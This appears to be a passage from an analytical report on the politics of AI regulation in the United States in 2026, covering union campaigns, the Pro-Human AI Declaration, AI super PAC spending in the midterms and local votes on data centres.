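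The second cause is keeping a human operator in autonomous vehicles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Federal Policy Principles* (2023), the Teamsters asked the federal government to write safety standards for these vehicles, including for what happens when the technology fails, and to stop regulating them by granting waivers. One of the union's regional councils says in *AI policy must put workers first* that it accepts technology that makes work safer but will fight employers who use autonomous vehicles to eliminate labour. Both documents cover a particular use of AI, and their proposals would not stop anyone from building a more capable model.

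The union has mostly pursued the idea in the states:

- **California:** The legislature passed AB 2286, a human operator bill, in 2024 with what the Teamsters (2024) called "strong bipartisan support". Newsom vetoed it. A narrower bill, AB 33, followed in 2025 from Assembly Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, a Democrat, and covered vehicles that deliver goods to homes and businesses (Air Freight News' *Teamsters endorse autonomous vehicle bill AB 33* (2025)).
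- **Texas:** Two bills in 2025, HB 4402 and SB 2425, would have required a trained operator in every autonomous vehicle, including heavy trucks, according to the Dallas Express.
- **Massachusetts:** Representative Jessica Giannino and Senator Paul Feeney sponsored a briefing in 2025 for a bill with a similar rule. The state police association joined the unions in supporting it, Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025) reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the requirement would effectively forbid driverless taxis.

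Unions have had more success blocking bills. By May 2026 labour groups had helped stall proposals to expand driverless vehicles in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). Congress had not passed a federal bill to help the industry either, despite the Trump administration's support. In *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026), a Teamsters spokesman says the union will oppose any bill that does not require human operators and give communities the right to make their own rules.

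This is weaker evidence of Republican support than it seems. Democrats control the legislatures of all four named states, and California's Democrats could have passed AB 2286 alone. The involvement of police officers is more promising because it turns a dispute about drivers' jobs into one about public safety, and a Republican can side with a union on public safety without endorsing organised labour. Supporters of a frontier-model bill have no equally obvious group of workers who could describe the danger to legislators from experience.

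### Workers outside the unions

Roughly a tenth of American workers belong to a union. In 2025 about 11 percent of construction workers were unionised, compared with 5.9 percent of workers in the rest of the private sector, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Bloomberg Law. Membership is much higher in government.

A union contract can protect only a very small part of an occupation. ABF Freight employs about 7,000 of the 3.6 million truck drivers that Reason counts in the United States, so the ban on driverless trucks in its contract covers about one driver in 500. State laws apply to everyone, so unions' lobbying matters more to workers outside the unions than their bargaining does, although those workers have no vote on what the unions lobby for.

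The AFL-CIO reports from its own survey that workers trust unions more than either party to push for AI policies that protect them (Ryan, 2026, *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says*). However, people may trust unions on workplace surveillance without agreeing with them about data centres.

Community organisations also claim to speak for workers without a union. One of them, Make the Road Action, campaigns in working-class Latino areas, among others. Two of its leaders write in *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times, that over 77 percent of the voters the group surveyed in part of Pennsylvania worried about the growth of data centres, especially because of electricity bills. The leaders want public oversight of AI, a jobs guarantee and a tax on AI companies. The group's canvassers did not reach a random sample, and they asked about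 an issue it campaigns on. Even so, the finding contrasts with the position of building trades leaders in the state, who defend data centres in the name of local workers.

Unions also differ in how well they represent the working class. Most teachers and many nurses have a degree. The call for a pause by the president of the American Federation of Teachers is therefore poor evidence of what voters without degrees want, although the union also represents school support staff and public employees. The construction unions, whose members usually learn their trade as apprentices, have the most to gain from data centres.

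## The Pro-Human Declaration and Assembly

Randi Weingarten had been in contact with the Future of Life Institute, the AI safety organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, for about a year when she called for a pause on dangerous frontier models. The institute's work is the best-documented attempt to build a lasting cross-party coalition from such contacts. In 2026 it brought left-wing, right-wing, labour and religious groups together for a private meeting in New Orleans, a joint declaration and a public assembly in Washington.

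### The New Orleans meeting

About 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026 without knowing who else would be there. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, a report for The Verge, writes that they included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressive organisers and MAGA commentators. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited them after trying out the idea at an earlier meeting in Manhattan. Nguyen dates the New Orleans meeting to early January, but the organisers' page, Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), gives January 26 to 28.

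Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The guest list was meant to be private, but the organisers' page lists about 100 people. Twelve of them worked for the institute and six for a company that seems to have helped run the event. The rest came from groups including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Heritage Foundation, PauseAI US and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and some were parents who had lost children. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute is the only union body on the page, and only a few people came from openly conservative organisations. The page may leave out some guests, but the guests were probably less evenly balanced than the later list of signatories suggests.

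The organisers chose not to invite anyone from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such events because of their size and money. The institute had included the industry in its 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, which produced 23 principles that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed. Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, said some of those former colleagues now ran companies that put the race ahead of safety, with the government's support. Leaving the companies out made agreement easier, but it also meant no developer was there to argue for speed or explain which rules would be hard to follow.

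Participants set aside their other disagreements. Javorsky kept hearing that they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if society got AI wrong. Joe Allen, formerly of Bannon's *War Room*, was surprised at how quickly people agreed, for instance that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots. Even the least popular principle in the declaration had the support of 94 percent of attendees. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the organisers chose the guests and the drafters had good reason to drop any divisive principle.

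### What the declaration demands

The institute released the declaration on March 4. In the institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) says the coalition wrote the declaration over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The institute wrote the preamble itself. AFP reported 34 principles in an article printed in Dawn, but the published text has 33. The organisers' draft listed a principle on honesty about AI's capabilities twice, which may explain the difference.

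| Theme | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | An off-switch for powerful systems; no systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Tests of chatbots for harm to mental health; labels on AI-generated content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; rights to see, correct and delete personal data |
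| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Legal liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives |

The labelling rule would cover content that people could reasonably mistake for human work. Criminal penalties would apply to executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children, or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. The personhood principle would stop governments from granting AI systems personhood and stop developers from building systems that deserve it.

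The signatories want a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". The wording closely follows an October 2025 statement that the institute also organised. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Bannon, Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Obama, among the signatories of that statement. All three also endorsed the declaration. Neither text specifies who would decide that scientists agree or that the public has consented.

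AI safety advocates gain most from the first theme, which includes independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them. This goes further than testing a finished model before release. But the declaration's most detailed testing rule concerns chatbots that worsen suicidal thoughts or mental illness, and does not cover dangerous capabilities.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has no principle on data centres, China, racial discrimination or collective bargaining. The signatories disagree about the first two, and the other two are priorities of the left that could have lost the declaration conservative support. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published a supplemental statement that added civil rights and collective bargaining. The institute supported "the spirit" of the principles but insisted that nobody should treat AI adoption as inevitable. The AFL-CIO itself did not sign,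 and The Verge corrected a report that it had.

The signatories include Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen and Ralph Nader on the left, and Bannon, Beck and the Institute for Family Studies on the right. The American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders also signed. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals endorsed the declaration as an individual. By November 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed, according to the website. They include Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later joined Microsoft, so at least one prominent figure from the industry that the organisers had kept out found the text acceptable.

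### The poll and the advertising

The institute commissioned a poll from Tavern Research to accompany the declaration. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), 1,004 likely voters answered online on February 19 and 20, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. For each of five themes, respondents read one statement in favour of limits and one against, then chose the one they agreed with more. A final pair of statements combined all five themes.

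| Statement in favour of limits | Chose it (%) | Chose the opposing statement (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control | 77 | 11 | 12 |
| AI must not concentrate control in a few hands | 69 | 16 | 15 |
| AI should not replace meaningful relationships | 73 | 15 | 11 |
| AI should increase human freedom | 73 | 13 | 14 |
| People who build AI must be responsible for its harms | 72 | 15 | 13 |
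| All five combined | 80 | 10 | 10 |

The combined statement began "AI should serve people, not replace them" and also mentioned children, families, privacy and abuse of power, so a respondent who cared about only one of these had a reason to choose that statement. The opposing statement was for low barriers and narrow liability and included the words "Markets should decide what works". It did not mention China or any particular benefit of AI, such as new medicines, so the comparison was not a hard test of support for limits.

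The institute says the principles are popular across the political spectrum. The total for the combined statement is nearly enough to prove this. Republicans made up 37 percent of the sample, so even if the 20 percent of respondents who did not choose that statement were all Republicans, 46 percent of Republicans still chose it.

The same reasoning does not work for superintelligence. Of all respondents, 69 percent agreed with the ban (45 percent strongly), 24 percent were not sure and 9 percent disagreed. If everyone who did not agree had been Republican, only about a sixth of Republicans would have supported it. The survey also gave respondents no argument against the ban. The overall level of support is more believable because Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the institute, reported a similar result from a different question in October 2025. In that poll, 30 percent of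 adults wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI, and another 34 percent wanted proof of safety and control first.

The institute's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, began on February 9, before the declaration came out. It had a budget of up to $8 million and ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, five states with Senate elections in 2026. The advertisements could make AI a more prominent issue for voters, but the institute, as a charity, could not endorse candidates.

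### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

The institute brought nearly 300 people to a Washington ballroom on September 15, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report republished by WKAR. Axios listed speakers from both parties, including Senator Marsha Blackburn and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The Catholic archbishop of San Francisco was also on the programme, along with Weingarten and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety fears.

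Sanders warned that AI could escape human control and eliminate tens of millions of jobs. He asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and he promised a bill with Casar for a permanent ban. A permanent ban goes beyond the declaration, which would let development resume once scientists and the public were satisfied. He also told AI executives to stop funding super PACs that attack candidates who favour guardrails.

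Bannon spoke next and told the audience, "We're not doomers." He shared Sanders's anger at the industry's power and said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". But he wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology and expel Chinese nationals from AI laboratories. *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bannon thought Congress would take too long to pass a law and wanted executive action instead.

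Their positions on China are compatible in principle. A government can withhold technology from a rival while negotiating arms limits with it, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. But Sanders's approach requires trust and regular contact between the two governments, while Bannon wants to end most contact between their AI industries. Their routes also differ in how long the results would last, because a later president can revoke an executive order more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Bannon's route depends entirely on Trump, whom Sanders accused from the same stage of "truly embarrassing" ignorance about AI. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) concluded that the speakers wanted stronger safeguards but did not agree on which ones.

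Support in Congress came mostly from the left. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, and Sanders was still making the same demands in the Senate in December. Just before the assembly, Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, had said that he supported guardrails but that companies should police safety themselves, because a moratorium would let China overtake the United States.

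Trump responded with the voluntary accord that six companies signed on September 29. They agreed to internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessments and a board committee to receive the results. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* judged that the commitments added little to what leading companies had already promised, although the accord left open the possibility of turning them into law.

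Campaigners have since acted mostly through separate projects. In October more than 60 online creators launched Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down. On November 12 Public Citizen, a signatory of the declaration, and three other nonprofits sued Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the nonprofits want a California court to stop the companies from developing anything more capable than their best current models. There is no sign that the assembly led to the suit or that conservative signatories helped with it.

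### Whether this is a coalition

Weingarten makes the best practical case that it is. She told Nguyen that her union could put only so much pressure on legislators over child safety by itself, but that they would become nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some allies across the aisle made the same demand. This is plausible, since a Republican can more safely dismiss a teachers' union alone than one joined by a group of evangelical pastors. But it works only if the groups press the same legislator for the same vote, which neither the declaration nor the assembly asked them to do.

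Tegmark called the declaration the first clear alternative to the industry's path to have such wide support. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), saying that Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing" on AI. The speeches in September show that this overstates their agreement. Broad support is still useful because it gives politicians in either party someone respectable to point to, and because the meetings can change how people argue, as one did for Catherine Bracy.

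Sceptics can argue that the coalition is largely the work of one organisation. The institute chose the guests, wrote the preamble, commissioned the poll, ran the advertisements and hosted the assembly. According to CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, its early supporters included Elon Musk and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. Opponents could call the coalition astroturf, as they did Humans First. The accusation would be unfair to the unions and churches, which have their own members and money and would survive without the institute, although their joint work might not.

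Efforts to build a more permanent organisation have had mixed results. Humans First, whose organisers included people on the New Orleans list, stopped being cross-party after a month. Aguirre, Frank McCourt of Project Liberty and others founded a newer body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, so the institute is no longer the only sponsor. The coalition has more than 50 member organisations, which it describes as technology, philanthropy, advocacy, policy and research groups on four continents. Its projects include designing alternative AI systems and helping countries other than the United States and China to cooperate. These projects may be worthwhile, but they would do little to win votes from Republican senators.

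It is also unclear how far the leaders speak for their members. For example, the AI policy that teachers' union delegates adopted in July does not endorse the declaration's position on superintelligence. Javorsky answers that the poll validated the principles with "real people". But the poll surveyed likely voters, and support from a majority of them does not commit a union's lobbyists or a church's congregations. Allen had told the New Orleans meeting that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement" and that a statement could only inspire one.

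The declaration's length is another problem, because legislators rarely pass 33 principles at once and allies have to know which ones the others would give up. They could not learn this from the vote in New Orleans, where people could approve every principle without choosing between any two. Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* also commits signatories only to the "spirit" of the text. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, is one of the few people who have said what they would refuse to trade. She told Axios that parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act.

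Weingarten replied that a campaign has to "start with a statement of principles". Since then, she and Bannon have both made frontier models a high priority. A bill that kept a dangerous model off the market until outside testers had cleared it would partly meet his demand for government approval and her demand for a pause. There is no public sign that the two have campaigned together for such a bill.

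## The 2026 elections and the votes on data centres

In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and local voters backed limits on data centres almost everywhere they could vote on them. Supporters of AI rules claimed both results as victories. Whether they were right depends on how much AI affected votes, and on whether people who reject a data centre near their town also want rules for frontier models.

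### How much AI mattered to voters

A candidate gains little from a popular position on an issue that voters rarely think about. AI's salience, or its importance to voters compared with other issues, was low at the start of 2026. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, an early 2026 presentation by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although AI had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue. In November, 23 percent of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

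The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy still came first among voters' concerns. The exit poll does not show that AI had climbed from 29th place to near the top, because voters in it did not rank issues against each other. They could call data centres a major factor without saying whether rent or health care mattered more. Data centres are also a narrower subject than AI, and the exit poll covered people who had just voted after months of campaigning, many of them in states where candidates talked about data centres constantly.

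Asking about a single issue can also inflate people's stated concern about it. In March, Blue Rose found that 56 percent of people were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, while 52 percent were concerned about losing a job for any reason. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the higher figure makes sense only if mentioning AI made people more worried. The 56 percent in the exit poll who called data centres at least a major factor may also include many people who would not have mentioned them without being asked.

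AI had nevertheless become unpopular. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said it would do society more harm than good, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

### The super PACs and their donors

Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC, began work in August 2025. By June 2026 it had received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and $100 million linked to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). It wants a single, light set of national rules for AI. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

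Leading the Future took its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, which had avoided talking about cryptocurrency in 2024. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Leading the Future's advertisements would discuss subjects such as jobs and immigration, even if that meant leaving out AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that their messages contradicted each other. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom Leading the Future also backed, called him a "MAGA warrior".

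Public First, which supports stricter rules, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs it with Chris Stewart, a Republican, and it also has an arm for each party. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, the nonprofit in the network, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that the money not go towards elections. Such a condition has a limited effect, because a gift that pays for lobbying frees other donors' money for campaigns.

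Public First's own advertising was often no more informative about AI. One of its advertisements for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, simply quoted Trump saying she "will never let you down". If voters did not hear about a candidate's position on AI, the result of the race cannot show what they thought of that position.

Guardrails Alliance, which launched in June 2026, describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. It mostly attacks candidates the industry supports. White reports that it spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican who got help from Leading the Future in her primary and lost in November. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says the group also spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and the Montana Republican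 Aaron Flint, who both lost.

### Why the totals differ

Reports of how much these groups spent vary by tens of millions of dollars.

| What the figure covers | Reported by | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, by its own count | NDTV Profit | More than 63 |
| Leading the Future | NDTV Profit | At least 54 |
| Both networks, primaries only | Sledge | 50.7 |
| All AI super PACs, House and Senate races | Stan | 79 |

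*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites Molly White's tracker for the $79 million. Yet the separate figures for Public First and Leading the Future add up to $117 million. Most of the difference is probably due to what counts as election spending. Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission what they spend for or against particular candidates for federal office, and Sledge also used those filings. A group's own total can include state elections, staff, polling and advertisements about an issue. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and a count of spending on congressional races would leave that out.

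The filings are therefore more useful for comparing what the two sides spent on Congress, while the groups' own figures better indicate their resources. Neither network was among the election's largest spenders. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

### The Bores primary

The networks spent more to support or oppose Alex Bores, who ran in New York's 12th congressional district, than they spent on any other candidate. Sledge counted $21.3 million, or 42 percent of their $50.7 million in primary spending. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI models. He was not close to being the front-runner when Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025, and Weigel observed that the attack boosted his campaign.

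Safety-minded super PACs spent $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to Fortune (2026). Some reports give the first figure as about $15 million because they count only the money from Public First. Micah Lasher won the Democratic nomination in June with 39 percent of the vote.

Leading the Future could fairly say that it had helped to defeat the author of a law it disliked. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of AI rules. Neither network had spent much to help him, and on election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Carson and other supporters of regulation argued that the result was no verdict on their cause. In an article that Encode published, Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress,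 dismissed that argument as spin from the losing side.

Leading the Future won, but it lost further funding from two donors. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, three times what the campaign against Bores had cost. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that the industry's spending had also made AI a more visible issue.

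The race offers little evidence about a cross-party coalition because all its voters were registered Democrats in Manhattan. The result can't show how Republicans would vote, and it is very weak evidence about voters without degrees.

### South Carolina and the Democratic wave

The industry spent more to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than any other candidate in a competitive general election. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on her ($4.1 million by other counts). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and campaigned for stronger protection of children online and phone-free schools. Andrews won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

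The race is poor evidence for Carson's conclusion that "being pro-data center can't help you", though the conclusion may be true. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Building the Future entered in the last weeks of the campaign, when Graham's seat already seemed to be in danger. Its spending may therefore have been a response to that danger rather than a cause of it. Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where Leading the Future had no comparable stake.

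When one party gains nationwide, its candidates win for reasons unrelated to their position on any single issue. The next table, drawn from White, Miller and colleagues, and NDTV Profit, lists some of the candidates the two networks took an interest in.

| Candidate | Party | Network that supported them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, South Carolina | Republican | Leading the Future | Lost |
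| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina | Republican | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Rhett Marques, Alabama | Republican | Public First | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts, Nebraska | Republican | Public First | Won |
| Celeste Maloy, Utah | Republican | Public First | Won |
| Jared Moskowitz, Florida | Democrat | Leading the Future | Won |
| Ben McAdams, Utah | Democrat | Leading the Future | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina | Democrat | Public First | Won |
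| Manny Rutinel, Colorado | Democrat | Public First | Won |

A candidate's party predicts the result better than the network's backing does. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans lost regardless of which side had backed them. Susan Collins, who co-sponsored the amendment that saved state AI laws in 2025, also lost. It does not follow that Republican voters punished her for the amendment, or that South Carolina's voters punished Graham for taking the industry's money.

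Public First won ten of its 17 races and did considerably better with Democratic candidates than with Republican ones. A Democratic wave would produce that split even if voters ignored AI, so the results are almost no help in judging whether a Republican can win by supporting AI rules. Advocates would need to compare Republicans who supported rules with similar Republicans in similar districts who did not.

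There were too few such candidates for a convincing answer. Suppose candidates usually finish about 5 points above or below what the national swing and their district's past votes would predict. With eight Republicans on each side of the comparison, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5 × √(1/8 + 1/8), or 2.5 points, and so a margin of error of about 5 points. Supporting AI rules would have to shift a candidate's result by more than that to be distinguishable from chance, and few single issues have so large an effect. Experiments with invented candidates avoid this problem, but they ask about hypothetical votes.

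The losses still matter in Congress because a bill on frontier models will need votes from some Republican senators, and some of the Republican Senate candidates Public First funded lost. Maloy may be the most useful of the winning House Republicans it backed, because she has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Two of the winning Democrats it backed, Rutinel and Scott Wiener of California, wrote major state AI laws.

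### Safe seats and misleading win rates

Leading the Future had a higher win rate than Public First, but many of its candidates were in seats their party was almost certain to hold. When Bloomberg counted, 41 of the 48 candidates it supported had won, or 85 percent, with two races still uncalled. The figure for Public First was 59 percent. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

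*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which a super PAC spreads small sums among likely winners to reward their loyalty and improve its record. A group that supported 40 certain winners and won only three of eight close races would still report 43 wins out of 48, or 90 percent. White shows how this worked for Fairshake, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and ten of the 18 competitive ones.

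Her figures for close races need the same care. In the twelve competitive contests called by the morning after the election, crypto and AI groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of the money on the losing side was cryptocurrency money in one race, the Ohio Senate election, so that total mostly reflects Fairshake's defeat there.

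A party can also lose a seat that was considered safe. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described Montana's 1st district as reliably Republican when Leading the Future started spending there in support of Aaron Flint. Flint won the primary but lost the general election in November.

Even successful candidates do not always do what their backers want. McAdams, one of the main recipients of Leading the Future's money, called for "federal guardrails" after his win. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation, which the group's donors oppose. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's spending. The industry has an easier task, though, because it only has to stop bills. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes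 in the Senate and advised its supporters to build "a broad coalition for action".

### Why people oppose data centres

Data centres gave voters something more concrete to oppose than a super PAC. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of a national sample of 1,000 adults, in which 65 percent opposed having a data centre built in their community, including 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans. In the NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose one.

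The researchers also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight percent of respondents mentioned environmental harm, such as the use of scarce water. Fifteen percent mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 percent mentioned utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry.

Utility bills probably matter more than that 10 percent suggests, because candidates and organisers kept returning to them. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that people raised utility bills and data centres almost every time (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). A data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills because the utility may have to build power plants and lines to supply it. The utility then asks regulators to let it recover the cost from its customers, and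 households pay a share unless regulators assign the whole cost to the data centre.

Anger at electricity bills and data centres had already affected an election in Georgia, where in November 2025 voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates Georgia Power. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that the company raised its bills six times in two years, to an average of $175 a month, and planned to spend $15 billion on new capacity, mostly for data centres. Analysts blame rising bills on grid repairs and protection against extreme weather as well as on data centres.

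Trump tried to answer the complaint with a "ratepayer protection pledge", in which technology companies, governors and utilities promised that data centres would pay their own way. In *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, Tom's Hardware judged the pledge too little, too late. It at least shows how the administration might reduce opposition without accepting any rule on AI itself.

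Many of the campaigners come from outside the AI debate. Capital B traces the movement largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged Elon Musk's xAI over its facility. They saw the facility as another case of industry placing pollution in Black neighbourhoods. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents had long fought pollution from warehouses and lorries, nearly 80 percent of voters backed restrictions on data centres. Residents proposed more than half of the November measures. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1. Building trades unions often sided with the companies.

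### Forty of forty-one measures

In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five local measures for the whole year. By November there were so many that news organisations reported different totals.

| Source | What it counted | For limits on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| The National Law Review | Local measures on November 3, all votes counted | 40 of 41 |
| Chen, citing Ballotpedia | All of 2026, as of November 4 | 46 of 47 decided |
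| FOX 2 Detroit, citing Rosebud Consulting | City measures in November | 44, with one against |
| NDTV Profit | Cities in November | 43 |
| Tom's Hardware, citing a tracker | Early results in ten states | 44 of 46 |

The count of 40 in The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) is the most reliable for election day, because it covers only the November 3 votes and was made after all the results were in. The Ballotpedia figure in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) is higher because it includes earlier votes. Trackers also had to decide what counts as a data-centre measure. For example, the 41 include a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. Some measures would have permitted a project, so a "no" vote was a vote for limits.

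The one exception, according to all the sources, was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected an extra review of certain industrial projects, including data centres.

Most of the restrictions are milder than headlines suggested. The votes were local, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six outright bans, though its title suggests that whole states banned data centres. The most common measures capped a facility's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, a fortieth of what a one-gigawatt site would use. One Maine measure paused construction for 180 days. Kansas had some of the strictest measures, including a ten-year ban, which only another public vote can lift, on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

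State law often protects projects that already have approval. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 300 local bans nationwide had delayed only three developments, with a combined demand of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027. On the evidence so far, local opposition is unlikely to do much to slow the training of frontier models. It may even help the largest companies because, according to The National Law Review, existing data centres will face less new competition.

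### Republican-leaning places

Nearly half of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio, which Trump has carried three times. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 21 there and cites an October poll by Ohio Northern University in which 55 percent of adults opposed a data centre in their community. Opinion hardly differed between cities, suburbs and farming areas.

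Large majorities in local votes usually require Republican support. Across all the November measures, 77 percent of voters opposed data-centre development. If half the voters in a town with that result were Republicans, at least 54 percent of them must have voted for limits, even if everyone else did too. The towns are not a random sample, because residents are more likely to organise a vote where they are already angry. But almost the same share of voters nationwide told the NBC exit poll they would oppose a data centre, so the towns may not be very unusual.

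CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. The poll also found majorities against data centres in urban, suburban and rural areas of the states it examined. It broke down the answers by party and place, which are poor substitutes for education or income, since a rural county contains both farm labourers and landowners.

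Researchers writing in The Conversation argue that the backlash helped Democrats. Among people who opposed data centres, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. However, a correlation in one survey does not establish that opposition to data centres led people to vote Democratic. Some may have chosen the party for other reasons and then adopted its candidates' view of data centres.

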